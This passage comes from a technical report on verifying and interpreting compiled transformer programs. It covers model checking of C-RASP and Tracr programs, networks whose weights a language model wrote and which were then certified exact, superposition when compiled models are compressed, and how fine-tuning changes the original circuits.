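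A model checker can cover infinitely many strings by induction. One example is the property that every string the parentheses program accepts ends in ")". For this property, $Q$ needs only one rule, "token is )". The property holds for one-letter strings, because after a single "(" the counts are 1 and 0 and `D` is false. For the inductive step, we let the counters have any values, add one letter and try to show that the property still holds.

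This first attempt fails when `L` is 0, `R` is 1 and `CV` is 0. A "(" then makes `L` and `R` equal while `CV` is still 0, so the program accepts a string that ends in "(". But no real string leads to those starting values, because `R` cannot exceed `L` without at least one violation. The proof needs an invariant, which is a statement that stays true after every letter. Here the invariant is that `CV` is never negative and is at least 1 whenever `L` is less than `R`. The induction step succeeds with this invariant. Kind 2 looks for invariants in some of its processes while others attempt the induction or search for counterexamples.

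*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every C-RASP program, whether it accepts at least one string. The proof turns systems of polynomial equations in whole numbers into programs that accept only strings whose letter counts solve the equations, and no algorithm can decide which of these systems have solutions. For a restricted fragment of C-RASP, which matches transformers with fixed numerical precision, checking all strings up to a computable length is enough to tell whether two programs accept the same strings. That length can grow exponentially with the size of the programs.

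### Which programs Jiang and colleagues checked

Jiang and colleagues combined the model checker with a method for learning programs from examples and tried both on 18 formal languages, including balanced parentheses, a block of a's followed by a block of b's, and equal blocks of a's, b's and c's. The learner receives 1,000 labelled strings of up to 100 letters and searches for a program by simulated annealing. It starts from some program and repeatedly changes one rule. It keeps any change that lowers a penalty for errors and program size, and occasionally keeps a worse program to avoid getting stuck. For 13 of the 18 languages, the learned program classified every training and held-out string correctly. For balanced parentheses, it classified 99.5% of the held-out strings correctly after about four seconds.

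The model checker can expose the errors in such near misses and prove the corrected program right. In one task, the learner looks for a small program equivalent to a given one. If Kind 2 finds a string on which the two programs differ, the learner adds it to the examples and searches again. For balanced parentheses this took 21 rounds, with 28 seconds of searching and 42 seconds of checking. The loop succeeded for 15 of the 18 languages within the 300-second limit. Checking took 10 to 91 seconds in total, or roughly two to four seconds per round. In a second task, the learner had to fit the examples while accepting only strings that a partial specification allows, and it succeeded for 11 languages.

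An equivalence proof is only as good as the program used as the specification. The appendix to Jiang and colleagues' report describes one language as the strings with at least as many a's as b's, but the program printed below that description requires at most as many a's as b's, so it rejects "aab". The program for strings containing at least one a counts the b's instead. These errors may be in the listing and not in the code that ran. But a model checker could not have caught them, because it compares programs with each other, not with the English description.

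### Proving a compiler correct for transformers

These proofs are about programs, not weights. Yang and Chiang prove on paper that for every C-RASP program there is a softmax transformer that computes it on strings of every length. Their proof covers the original language, without the added windows. Tracr, in contrast, needs a maximum length in advance and approximates some operations.

In Yang and Chiang's construction, an attention head counts by attending equally to the beginning-of-sequence token, all earlier positions and the current one. This gives an average, so the network stores a count $C$ at position $i$ as $C/(i+1)$. Two counts at the same position have the same denominator, so an MLP can compare them without undoing the division. The parentheses program needs two layers because `CV` counts violations that depend on other counts.

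Layer normalization would otherwise break the non-interference argument for `frac_prevs`, so the construction also stores every value twice, once with its sign reversed. The entries of each vector then always have mean zero, and normalization can only rescale them. This takes about two dimensions of the residual stream for each variable in the program, according to *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026). Truth values survive through all later layers, but a later comparison can overwrite a count, so a contract can guarantee only the truth values to the rest of the network.

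The theorem assumes exact arithmetic. If two counts differ by one, the values the network stores for them at position $n$ differ by only $1/(n+1)$, and 16-bit numbers may not be precise enough to distinguish them after a few thousand tokens. A property that Kind 2 proves for strings of every length would therefore hold for a running transformer only up to some length.

Compiler proofs for other kinds of network are recent too. In *Compiling to linear neurons*, Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues (2025) present Cajal, a small language for programs over true and false values. Its compiler represents true as the vector (1, 0), false as (0, 1) and functions as matrices. They prove that, for every such program that returns true or false, the compiled neurons output the encoding of the program's result. The theorem extends to programs whose inputs come from other compiled Cajal code. But if a learned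 network supplies an input like (1.3, 4.7), which encodes neither value, it violates the assumption in the compiled module's contract, and the theorem no longer applies. *Compiling to recurrent neurons* (2025) extends the approach to programs that repeat a step, but neither compiler produces transformers.

### Weights written by a language model

*Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, November 2026) replaced the compiler with a language model. Nobody can prove that a language model will always write correct networks, so each network it writes has to be checked.

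The model receives a specification in plain language and a fixed architecture, and it writes a short Python program that sets every weight without training data or gradient steps. The main suite has 15 networks, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified 12 as exact on a stated set of inputs, each in about a minute or less. One of the 12, which computes the day of the week, first needed a correction because the model had written a constant as 4 instead of 5, so every date was off by one day. A thirteenth network computes US income tax to within \$1.90. The other two do tasks with no exact answer, such as decoding a noisy signal.

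None of the 15 is a transformer. They are MLPs and convolutional, recurrent and graph networks. These six show the range of certificates:

| Network | Type | Inputs covered | How the check works | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic | MLP | All 327,680 | Runs every input | 4.5 s |
| Card-number checksum | MLP | All $10^{16}$ strings of 16 digits | Tracks 145 possible internal states | 0.1 s |
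| Network routing | MLP | All $2^{32}$ addresses | Runs the $2^{20}$ patterns the weights can tell apart | 23 s |
| Is the king in check? | Convolutional | Boards with one white king and no adjacent kings | Gives the question to a solver | 63 s |
| Gene finder | Convolutional and recurrent | DNA of every length | Checks every transition between 3 states | Under 1 s |
| Shortest paths | Graph | Graphs of every size with edge lengths 1 to 5 | Checks one local update, then uses induction | 2 s |

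The checksum shows how a checker can cover $10^{16}$ inputs in a tenth of a second. The rule doubles every second digit, adds up all the resulting digits and accepts the number if the total is divisible by 10. Each of the 16 positions contributes between 0 and 9, so the total can take 145 values, from 0 to 144. The hidden units depend only on this total. The checker goes through the string digit by digit and merges all prefixes that leave the network in the same state, so at the end it has 145 cases left to check.

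### Why small integers make the proofs cheap

Rounding was by far the largest error in the `frac_prevs` model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues remove it for most of their networks by using the fact that 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent every whole number up to $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, exactly. If a unit's weights and inputs are whole numbers, and the absolute values of the terms it adds sum to at most $2^{24}$, then every partial sum is a whole number in that range. No step rounds, whatever order the hardware adds the terms in. The same argument works for short binary fractions such as 3/4. In the checksum network, the largest such sum of absolute values is 44,405.

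A proof in ordinary integer arithmetic therefore applies directly to the running network. Nothing in gradient descent favors weights like these. The argument also doesn't extend to softmax attention, because exponentials and averages such as 1/3 are not short binary fractions. For weights like 0.01, Bhattacharjee and colleagues add up the possible rounding errors layer by layer, which is why the guarantee for the tax network is so loose. When the network was run on whole-dollar incomes, its error was at most 18 cents.

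These certificates also find faults that tests miss. The shortest-path network had passed every test on graphs of up to 200 nodes, but the proof shows it is correct only for distances up to 4,096. In a chain whose edges each have length 5, the first error should therefore come at the 820th edge, and it did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately changed individual weights. Random tests with 20,000 inputs missed 42 of the 567 changes that made a network inexact, while the certificates classified every change correctly.

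However, the checker itself can be wrong. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) warns that solvers for neural networks have bugs and numerical errors, and it recommends that they output proofs for a separate, simpler program to check. The specification can also be wrong. A network with an outdated tax table would pass if the specification used the same table.

To test whether Claude Opus 5.5 was only recalling familiar circuits, Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated 30 new specifications with random tables and had it write one network for each. They certified 25 of the first submissions as exact. The other five, all tax schedules, were off by at most 11 cents at every whole-dollar income tested.

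### Gradient descent on the same architectures

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained ten of the tasks by gradient descent, using the same architectures or versions four times as wide. The networks trained on the checksum were still at chance after more than 10 million examples. Any 15 of the 16 digits give no information about whether a number is valid, so there is no partial pattern to learn. Networks trained on the Roman numeral task with numbers from 1 to 999 got every number from 1,000 to 3,999 wrong. Networks trained to find the day of the week for dates from 1900 to 2099 got 7 to 15% right in other centuries, where guessing would give 14%. The inputs for some of those centuries' digits were always zero in training, so the gradient never adjusted their weights to the data.

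Trained networks did better on some tasks, reaching 98% on routing and 89% on chess, and on Sudoku they classified all 12,000 test grids correctly in every run. The comparison also favors the language model, because it could read the rule and gradient descent used only examples. But even the perfect Sudoku score doesn't prove that the trained networks would classify every grid correctly. The certificate for the written Sudoku network compares its weights with a known template, and there is no reason to expect a learned network's weights to match that template.

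### A Breakout network with 815 non-zero weights

Bhattacharjee and colleagues built on a blog post by researchers at MIT, which had reported earlier that month that GPT-6 Astra could write network weights directly in a single reply. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated some of those experiments at the Alan Turing Institute in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. One network, an MLP with two hidden layers of 32 units rather than a transformer, plays Breakout, a game in which a paddle keeps a ball in play. Astra gave only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights nonzero values and used only six units in the first layer.

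Two of these units track the ball's direction and four predict the column where it will land. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. Weights of up to 1,000 make its units behave like on/off switches. Goworek and colleagues asked two language models to translate the weights back into Python without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. This is good evidence that the translations are right, but it does not prove that they are right for every state.

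Such clean structure seems to depend on having a program to write down. A network trained on the same game had almost no zero weights. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task with no obvious short program, it averaged 50% accuracy, while a trained network of the same shape reached 97%.

### Are any of these proofs modular?

Jiang and colleagues put each translated program into a single Lustre component and verify it as a whole. Kind 2 supports contracts, so they could have split a program into components and proved each one separately, but programs with a handful of rules hardly need this. Most of the *Spec2Weights* certificates are also produced by checking the network as a whole, either by running it on every input or by giving all of it to a solver.

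The gene finder is the clearest exception. It reads DNA three letters at a time, and its check has three parts. For each of the 64 possible triplets, the convolutional layer must switch on only that triplet's unit. Assuming this, the recurrent layer must correctly track whether the current position is inside a gene, which the checker confirms for all 64 triplets in each of three states. For every combination of state and triplet, the output layer must then output the triplet's amino acid if the position is inside a gene, and "not in a gene" otherwise. Each part's guarantee is the next part's assumption, and together they cover DNA of every length. The shortest-path proof is modular in a different way, because all nodes use the same weights at every step. One contract for a single update therefore covers graphs of every size by induction.

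Yang and Chiang's proof about transformers is also modular. It goes through the program one level of counting at a time and gives each value its own dimensions, but it proves that suitable weights exist without checking any particular network. Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified networks with particular weights but no attention heads, so they did not have to bound a softmax or show that one head does not change another's values.

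## Compressing compiled models into fewer dimensions

The proof for `frac_prevs` was short largely because no two variables share a direction in the residual stream. A learned model probably has to represent far more variables than it has dimensions, so its variables have to share directions. Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to compress two of their compiled models, to see what happens to a known program when its variables have to share directions too.

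### Five features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied this kind of sharing in very small networks. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that a network represents as a direction. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. At most $n$ directions in an $n$-dimensional space can be exactly orthogonal, but the number that can be nearly orthogonal grows exponentially with $n$. The drawback is interference, which means that when one feature is active, a reading along another feature's direction is no longer exactly zero.

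"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a small network trained to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented each of the two most important ones in its own dimension and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a regular pentagon.

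How often features are active matters because interference adds up when several are active at once. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31, and non-neighbouring directions have −0.81. If only one feature is active, with the value 1, the readings for the other four are 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81, which a ReLU with a small negative bias turns into zeros. If the two features on either side of a third are both active, the reading for the inactive feature between them is 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, which is higher than the reading for each active feature, 1 − 0.81 = 0.19.

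Elhage and colleagues suggest that trained networks may be noisy simulations of larger, sparser networks whose features do not interfere with one another. Researchers normally have to guess what the larger network is, but when they compress a compiled model, they already have it, because it is the model they started with.

### One projection for every layer

The compression uses a single matrix $W$ with $D$ rows and $d$ columns, where $D$ is the original size of the stream and $d$ is the smaller one. Row $i$ is the direction in the small space that now represents original dimension $i$. Whenever a layer writes to the stream, the model multiplies by $W$, and whenever a layer reads, it multiplies by $W^T$. A layer that used to read the row vector $x$ therefore reads

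$$x\,W W^{T}.$$

The entry of $WW^T$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of the directions for variables $i$ and $j$, so this matrix records every overlap. Without interference it would be the identity matrix, which is impossible when $d$ is smaller than $D$. (Lindner and colleagues print it as $W^TW$, but for a $W$ of this shape that product has only $d$ rows, too few for one per variable.)

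All the layers' own weights stay frozen. Training changes only $W$, to minimise the average of

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} + \sum_{i} \lVert h_i(x) - \hat h_i(x) \rVert^2.$$

The first term of the loss penalises wrong answers. The second compares the output $\hat h_i$ of each layer in the compressed model with the output $h_i$ of the same layer in the original, to discourage the compressed model from finding another way to do the task. Training ran for 300,000 steps and took one to four hours on two processor cores. Training a separate projection for each layer, or some of the frozen weights, might have made the result more realistic, but it would also have given the compressed model more freedom to depart from the program.

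### Counting x's in six dimensions

The `frac_prevs` model did its task essentially as well with six dimensions as with its original 14, but the error grew below six. In a version with eight dimensions, Lindner and colleagues found that `tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly had their own dimensions. The model no longer had directions for a, b and c, since the program never needs to tell those letters apart. The directions for the five positions overlapped, which does relatively little harm because each token has only one position. Principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most, did not pick out the variables that the program needs.

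`tokens:x` and `is_x` also shared some space, which Lindner and colleagues attributed to the two variables carrying the same information. After MLP 1 has run, both are 1 at every x and 0 everywhere else. Suppose, for illustration, that `is_x` has 0.7 on the diagonal of the overlap matrix and overlaps `tokens:x` by 0.3. If nothing else interferes, the averaging head reads 0.7 + 0.3 = 1 at every x and 0 elsewhere, as in the compiled model. This overlap is harmless, but proving that requires knowing that the two variables always match. A non-interference check that required zeros in the weights would reject the model.

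The contract for MLP 1 needs a similar repair. It assumed that the token directions hold a one-hot encoding, but for an "a" they now hold almost nothing. The MLP only uses `tokens:x`, so it is enough to assume that this reading is close to 1 for an x and close to 0 for any other token.

The attention head is more sensitive to overlap. To compute a plain average, it needs equal scores for all the positions it selects, and Tracr multiplies scores by 100. If overlap raises one position's score by 0.01 before the multiplication, the final score is 1 higher and that position gets about 2.7 times the weight of the others. The compressed model's answers are good, so $W$ must keep these scores nearly equal or shrink them all. A prover can read the equality directly from the original model's matrix, but in the compressed model it would have to bound the difference for every pair of selected positions.

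### A sorting model that changes its encoding

The second program, `sort_unique`, sorts a list of numbers without duplicates.

```
below = select(tokens, tokens, <)
target_pos = selector_width(below)
result = aggregate(select(target_pos, indices, ==), tokens)
```

For each token, `selector_width` counts the smaller tokens in the list. This count is the token's target position in the sorted list. Each position then copies the token whose target matches it. On 3, 1, 2 the targets are 2, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 2, 3. In the compiled model, Attn 1 and MLP 1 compute the targets and Attn 2 moves the tokens. Lindner and colleagues describe a count of smaller tokens, but they print `<=` in the first line, which would also count the token itself and shift every target by one.

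After compression, the model still sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones stayed around 0.8, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are orthogonal. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to `target_pos`. The compiled model stores it as a one-hot vector with a direction for each possible target. The compressed model used a single dimension, which suggests that it stores the target as a number. Gradient descent produced this change even though the loss penalised it throughout training.

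In a modular proof of the compiled model, MLP 1 guarantees a 1 in the direction of the correct target and a 0 in the directions of the others, and Attn 2 assumes this. In the compressed model, both the guarantee and the assumption are false, but the output is still right because sorting only requires MLP 1 and Attn 2 to use the same encoding. A verifier would find counterexamples to the old contract even though the model sorts correctly, because the contract describes an encoding that the model no longer uses. Lindner and colleagues call this change of encoding a setback for adding compression to the compiler, since the compiler's annotations stop being the exact ground truth, but they also see a chance to learn how networks tend to represent information.

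A restated contract would specify the target but not its encoding. It would need a decoder, a function that maps the vector in the stream to a target. MLP 1 would guarantee that the decoded value is close to the number of smaller tokens, and Attn 2 would assume this and guarantee that it copies the right token. The error in the decoded value, including anything other modules add along the same direction, has to be less than half the distance between neighbouring targets.

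Attn 2 also needs a new proof, and a single number, the target $t$, is not enough for this head. A head's score is a linear function of what it reads from the position it might copy, so if it reads only $t$, the score is highest at one end of the range. The head could select the token with target 0 or the one with the largest target, but it could not select target 1 from 0, 1 and 2. A score of $2it - t^2$ would work for output position $i$, because it equals $i^2 - (t-i)^2$ and so peaks at $t = i$, but the stream must then contain $t^2$ or something equivalent. Lindner and colleagues do not identify what else the compressed head reads, and the contract would have to include it.

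### How much overlap a proof can tolerate

For variables that are simply on or off, it is easy to work out how much interference is safe. Give each feature a direction $w_i$ of length 1 and a value $x_i$. A module that reads along $w_i$ gets

$$x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} x_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j).$$

If $k$ other features are active, none has a value above 1, and none overlaps $w_i$ by more than $\mu$ in either direction, then the error is at most $k\mu$. A module that outputs "on" when the reading exceeds 0.5 is therefore always right if $k\mu < 0.5$. With $\mu = 0.1$, up to four other features can be active. If the next module needs an exact 0 or 1, the two-ReLU function that cleans up the output of soft attention can restore it from errors of up to 1/4, which allows only two other active features at the same $\mu$.

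These are small numbers even for a toy program. When the averaging head in `frac_prevs` reads `is_x` at an "a", three other features are active: the letter, its position and the constant `one`. The bound then requires $\mu$ to be below 1/6. But a theorem of Lloyd Welch implies that among any 14 unit vectors in six dimensions, some pair overlaps by at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{14-6}{6 \cdot 13}} \approx 0.32.$$

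So the simple bound could not certify a six-dimensional model that treated all 14 variables alike. The learned projection instead drops some variables and puts much of the overlap between positions, which are never active together. A prover could use this by summing the actual overlaps of features that can be active at the same time, instead of using the largest overlap for all of them.

The bound also assumes that all the errors have the same sign. If their signs are random, 25 active features with overlaps of 0.1 typically produce an error of about 0.5, compared with 2.5 in the worst case. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives one result for recovering a random set of active features and another for the worst possible set. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), notes that any claim about recovering features has to specify which inputs can occur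 and how the features are read out. A contract has to specify both as well, and a guarantee about every input has to cover the worst case among the feature combinations the program allows.

### Models that fail before they reach superposition

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) later compressed Tracr models for reversing and sorting sequences. They hoped to produce controlled amounts of superposition but mostly produced none.

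They measure superposition without using the program's variables. They train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. If $p_i$ is direction $i$'s share of the total activation over many inputs, the number of effective features is

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Four directions with equal shares give $F = 4$. With shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, $F$ is about 2.6, because the rarely used directions contribute less. Dividing $F$ by the number of dimensions gives a ratio, and a ratio above 1 counts as superposition.

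The compiled models handle up to five tokens from a vocabulary of five, and the reversal model has 45 dimensions. The compression followed the 2023 procedure with some changes, including adding a ReLU after the projection to remove small interference and weighting the match between layers 100 times as heavily as the match between outputs. The number of effective features settled at 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting, the same as in transformers trained from scratch on these tasks, so most of the reversal model's 45 dimensions were redundant. As that model shrank, its ratio of effective features to dimensions rose from about 0.3 towards 1 and stopped there. With still fewer dimensions, the model lost features instead of overlapping them, and its accuracy fell and then collapsed.

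Bereska and colleagues think the likely reason is a lack of sparsity. Superposition works in toy models because most features are inactive on most inputs, but reversing or sorting a sequence uses the same kinds of information on every input. This explanation seems to conflict with the 2023 account, in which the positions could overlap because they are sparse.

The two results probably conflict less than they seem to. With five positions, each position flag is off 80% of the time, and in the toy model that level of sparsity was enough to fit four features in two dimensions but not five. Every token also has exactly one letter and one position, so the flags are never nearly all off at once. Reversal needs every token and position, while `frac_prevs` could discard three letters. The two groups also counted different things. Lindner and colleagues counted overlaps between named variables, so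 `tokens:x` and `is_x` count as two even though they carry the same information. An autoencoder may well merge variables that always rise and fall together. The 2023 result shows that a program's variables can overlap, which is weaker than showing that a model holds more independent features than it has dimensions. Compressing models with a vocabulary of 50 would test the sparsity explanation, since each token flag would be off about 98% of the time.

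Bereska and colleagues call these experiments exploratory. Their feature counts depend on the autoencoder's settings and are more reliable for comparing models than as absolute numbers, although the researchers think the close match with the number of dimensions may make these counts meaningful. A compiled model and a trained model could have equal counts but different features.

*InterpBench* (2024), a collection of transformers with known circuits, notes that a model that performs only one small task may have too few features to show superposition. One way around this is to train a model so that several known circuits share one MLP, as in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*. Another difficulty is that components that were idle in the compiled model stay idle after linear compression, so `frac_prevs` in six dimensions still has two layers that do nothing.

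### Compression without gradient descent

A compiler can save some dimensions without creating any overlap. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) modifies ALTA, another compiler for transformers, so that a variable with two values takes one dimension instead of two. The encoding is still known exactly, so a contract only has to be rewritten to match it.

Going further means letting whole circuits overlap, and this is much harder than storing features. *Circuits in Superposition 2* describes a way to pack many small MLPs of width $d$ into one large MLP of width $D$ when only $z$ of them are active at a time. If the large network only had to store features, its capacity would grow exponentially with $D$. If it has to compute with them over several layers, the number of circuits that fit is at most about

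$$\frac{D^2}{z^2 d^2},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. The difference arises because a circuit's weights remain in the network when the circuit is inactive. Active circuits leak into inactive ones, and in the next layer the leak returns as noise. The largest errors therefore appear only from the second layer onwards, and an experiment with a single layer would miss them.

The construction assumes that an inactive circuit outputs exactly zero when the noise entering it is small. *Rotations in Superposition* tried the method on hand-coded circuits that rotate two-dimensional vectors, and this assumption failed because a rotation turns a small input into an equally small output. The paper therefore gave each circuit an on/off flag and used two ReLUs at every layer to remove noise from the flag. With a simpler one-ReLU rule, an error of 0.01 would double at each layer and reach 0.64 after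 six. Even with the two-ReLU version, a network of width 1,000 had difficulty holding about 500 circuits of width 4, only twice as many as would fit without sharing dimensions.

Whether training finds arrangements like this seems to depend on the loss. One toy model appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, showed that its advantage came from an unintended effect of the architecture, which mixed other inputs into each target. When they removed the mixing, the model did no better than one that computes 50 of the functions and ignores the rest. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) then replaced squared errors with fourth powers, which penalize ignoring a function completely more heavily, and training found a solution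 that approximates all 100. Both compression experiments on Tracr models compared layers using squared errors, which may be part of why those models dropped features when they had too few dimensions.

Interference is easy to find in a trained language model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines a one-layer transformer with 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" raises the probability that "utions" comes next, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. The connection makes the prediction slightly worse whenever it has an effect, but the rest of the network usually outweighs it. Many other connections do almost nothing, and removing the least influential 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. Such a model does not satisfy strict non-interference, so a proof would have to bound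 each unwanted contribution and show that the useful contributions exceed the sum of those bounds.

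## Fine-tuning a compiled counting model

Fine-tuning means training an existing network further on a new task, usually with smaller steps than the original training used. It lets all the weights change, whereas Lindner and colleagues froze the weights inside every layer when they compressed their models. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023, revised 2024) fine-tuned two Tracr models and examined what was left of the original programs.

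The first model counts the a's in a string, and they trained it to count b's instead. With shorter variable names, its program is

```
is_a   = (tokens == "a")
pick   = select(is_a, indices, ==)
count  = selector_width(pick)
result = aggregate(select(indices, indices, ==), count)
```

The second line, oddly, compares each letter's flag, 0 or 1, with the index of the position collecting information. Position 1 therefore selects all the a's, position 0 selects all the other letters, and later positions select nothing. The number of a's appears only at position 1, the second in the string. In the last line, each position copies its own count, which changes nothing.

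The compiled model has three blocks, each with one attention head and one MLP. We know what each part does from the program. The MLP in block 1 writes the flags. Block 2 counts the a's in Tracr's usual way. If there are $w$ a's, its head returns $1/(1+w)$ at position 1, and its MLP turns this into $w$. The head in block 3 copies the result. The head in block 1 and the MLP in block 3 are unused.

### Noise, step sizes and a shortcut in the data

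Jain and colleagues found that training a compiled model is unstable, with sudden spikes in the gradient, because most of its weights are exactly zero. They therefore added slight Gaussian noise to all the weights, too little to hurt the model's performance. They also used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, in which each step carries over part of the previous ones, instead of an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. Training ran for 10,000 steps of 96 strings each. The learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, was 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001.

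The noise complicates a proof before training starts, because the non-interference check for `frac_prevs` relied on blocks of zeros in the weights and the noise removes them. Every module now writes a little in every direction, so a prover has to bound these small writes, much as it would bound the overlaps in a compressed model.

The training data contained a possible shortcut. In some strings, the number of b's exceeded the number of a's by a fixed amount $q$, and Jain and colleagues varied the share of such strings from 0 to 100%. Suppose $q$ is 2 and every training string follows this pattern. Then "count the b's" and "count the a's and add 2" give the same answer throughout training, but on a string with three a's and four b's, the first rule gives 4 and the second gives 5. A pattern like this, which holds in the training data but not in general, is called a spurious correlation.

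The table gives the percentage of test strings without the pattern for which the fine-tuned model counted the b's correctly.

| Learning rate | 0% of training strings follow the pattern | 50% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| 0.01 | 98.8 | 95.9 | 97.0 | 39.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.001 | 27.2 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.0001 | 28.7 | 5.6 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

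(At the lowest rate, the full set of results for 90% is identical to the set for 80% at 0.001, which may be a copying error.)

The models trained only on strings with the pattern were correct on 94 to 100% of test strings that also had it, at every learning rate. So they had learned something other than counting b's that worked on the training data.

### Where the head attends after training

Jain and colleagues then plotted how much attention the head in block 2 gave to each letter. After training at 0.001 without the shortcut, the head still attended to the a's but had not learned to attend to the b's. This model did poorly at both tasks, giving the number of a's 26% of the time and the number of b's 27% of the time on strings without the pattern. At 0.01 the head attended to both the a's and the b's, and at 0.1 the original attention pattern broke down. When all the training strings followed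 the pattern, the head kept attending to the a's even at 0.1.

In the main text, they conclude that the attention pattern changes only when the learning rate is large enough and there is no spurious correlation. Their appendix suggests a more gradual change. At a learning rate of 0.01, attention to b's falls as the share of patterned strings rises, and almost disappears only at 100%. The accuracies also suggest this, since a model that gets 97% of the unpatterned strings right after training on 80% patterned ones must be getting some information about the b's.

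The maps also don't explain how the model at 0.01 counts b's. If the head attended equally to the a's, the b's and the BOS token, it would return $1/(1+a+b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two counts. The result would be 1/17 for both six a's with ten b's and ten a's with six b's. The model must distinguish the letters in some other way, perhaps by attending to them unequally or by copying different values from them.

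### Wrappers

Jain and colleagues explain the shortcut with what they call a wrapper. The original model computes a function $f$, here the number of a's. Fine-tuning may leave $f$ in place and add a small transformation $g$, the wrapper, so that the model returns $g(f(x))$. In the counting task, $g(n) = n + q$ would fit all the patterned data.

To test for a wrapper, they tried to remove it by pruning, which means setting selected weights to zero. If $L$ is the loss on the old task of counting a's, then setting a weight $w_i$ to zero changes it by roughly

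$$-\,w_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}.$$

Removing the weights with the largest product of weight and gradient should therefore help the old task most. In models trained on patterned data at 0.01 or 0.001, removing a single weight could raise accuracy at counting a's by more than 60 percentage points. The pruned model still gave a variety of answers, so the gain did not come from repeating one common count. Pruning had no such effect without the shortcut.

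This is good evidence that much of the old computation survives behind a small change, but it doesn't show that the change is exactly "add $q$". A model that always added $q$ to the correct number of a's would never return the correct number itself. After training on fully patterned data, however, the models returned the correct number on 4 to 36% of unpatterned strings, depending on the learning rate. Jain and colleagues do not report how often the output equals the number of a's plus $q$, which would have tested the wrapper directly.

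They also tried to restore the old task by retraining on it at a lower learning rate. A model fine-tuned at 0.01 recovered its attention to the a's even when they retrained it at only 0.0001. It relearned the old task in far fewer steps than a control model that had learned to count b's but never had the program for a's. After fine-tuning at 0.1, retraining at 0.001 did not restore the old attention pattern.

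If a model relearns its old task quickly, that suggests its old parts are still there, but correct answers can't show that those parts satisfy their contracts again. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) gives a small example with two Tracr models that detect an "a" followed by a "b". One uses a single joint rule, and the other combines separate tests for "the previous letter is a" and "this letter is b". Their internal computations differ, but their outputs agree at all 98 positions in the 30 possible strings of one to four letters.

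### Finding a letter by rank

The second compiled model finds the fifth letter of a list in alphabetical order. (Jain and colleagues call it the fifth largest, with a as the largest letter.) For b, d, a, f, h, m, x, p, q, n the answer is h. The head in block 1 compares the letters so that the model can count, for each one, how many others come before it in the alphabet. The MLP in block 2 flags the letter with a count of 4, and the head in block 3 copies that letter. Fine-tuning trained the model to find a letter of a different rank. In one version this was the seventh letter, which a programmer could find just by changing the 4 to a 6.

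In this task, fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate, 0.0001, preserved the comparison in block 1 but changed how the model read the result. The model got 89 to 97% of unpatterned lists right, even when the new answer was a fixed distance from the old one in every training list. Shifting the old answer along the alphabet would have worked just as well on those training lists. Changing the rank may have been easier for gradient descent than shifting every letter, whereas in the counting task the shortcut was easier.

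At the three higher rates, training distorted the comparison. Jain and colleagues link this to poor performance on the new task. That explanation fits the results at 0.001, where accuracy was below 30%, but not those at 0.1, where accuracy on unpatterned lists was above 92% unless all the training lists followed the pattern. A model with that accuracy must have learned another way to do the task.

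Jain and colleagues' broader claim that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities rests mostly on other experiments. They trained transformers of about 3 million parameters from scratch on strings from an artificial grammar, and larger ones on children's stories. In the grammar models, pruning 5 to 15 neurons could restore performance on the old counting task. Linear probes, which are simple readouts trained to predict a quantity from the residual stream, could usually still recover the old count. For the compiled models, they plotted MLP outputs instead of using probes, and units that respond to *a* were still active after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01. They regard the findings as consistent across all settings, but on the rank task three of the four learning rates damaged the compiled comparison.

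### Which contracts survive

The wrapper account suggests how a modular proof of the counting model would change after training on fully patterned data.

| Module | Contract in the compiled model | Evidence after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MLP in block 1 | Flags every a and no other letter | Units for a still respond in the activation plots |
| Head in block 2 | Position 1 attends equally to each a and the BOS token | Attention still goes to the a's |
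| MLP in block 2 | Turns $1/(1+w)$ into $w$ | The final answer is usually no longer $w$, so this part or a later one has changed |
| Head in block 3 | Each position copies its own count | No separate test |

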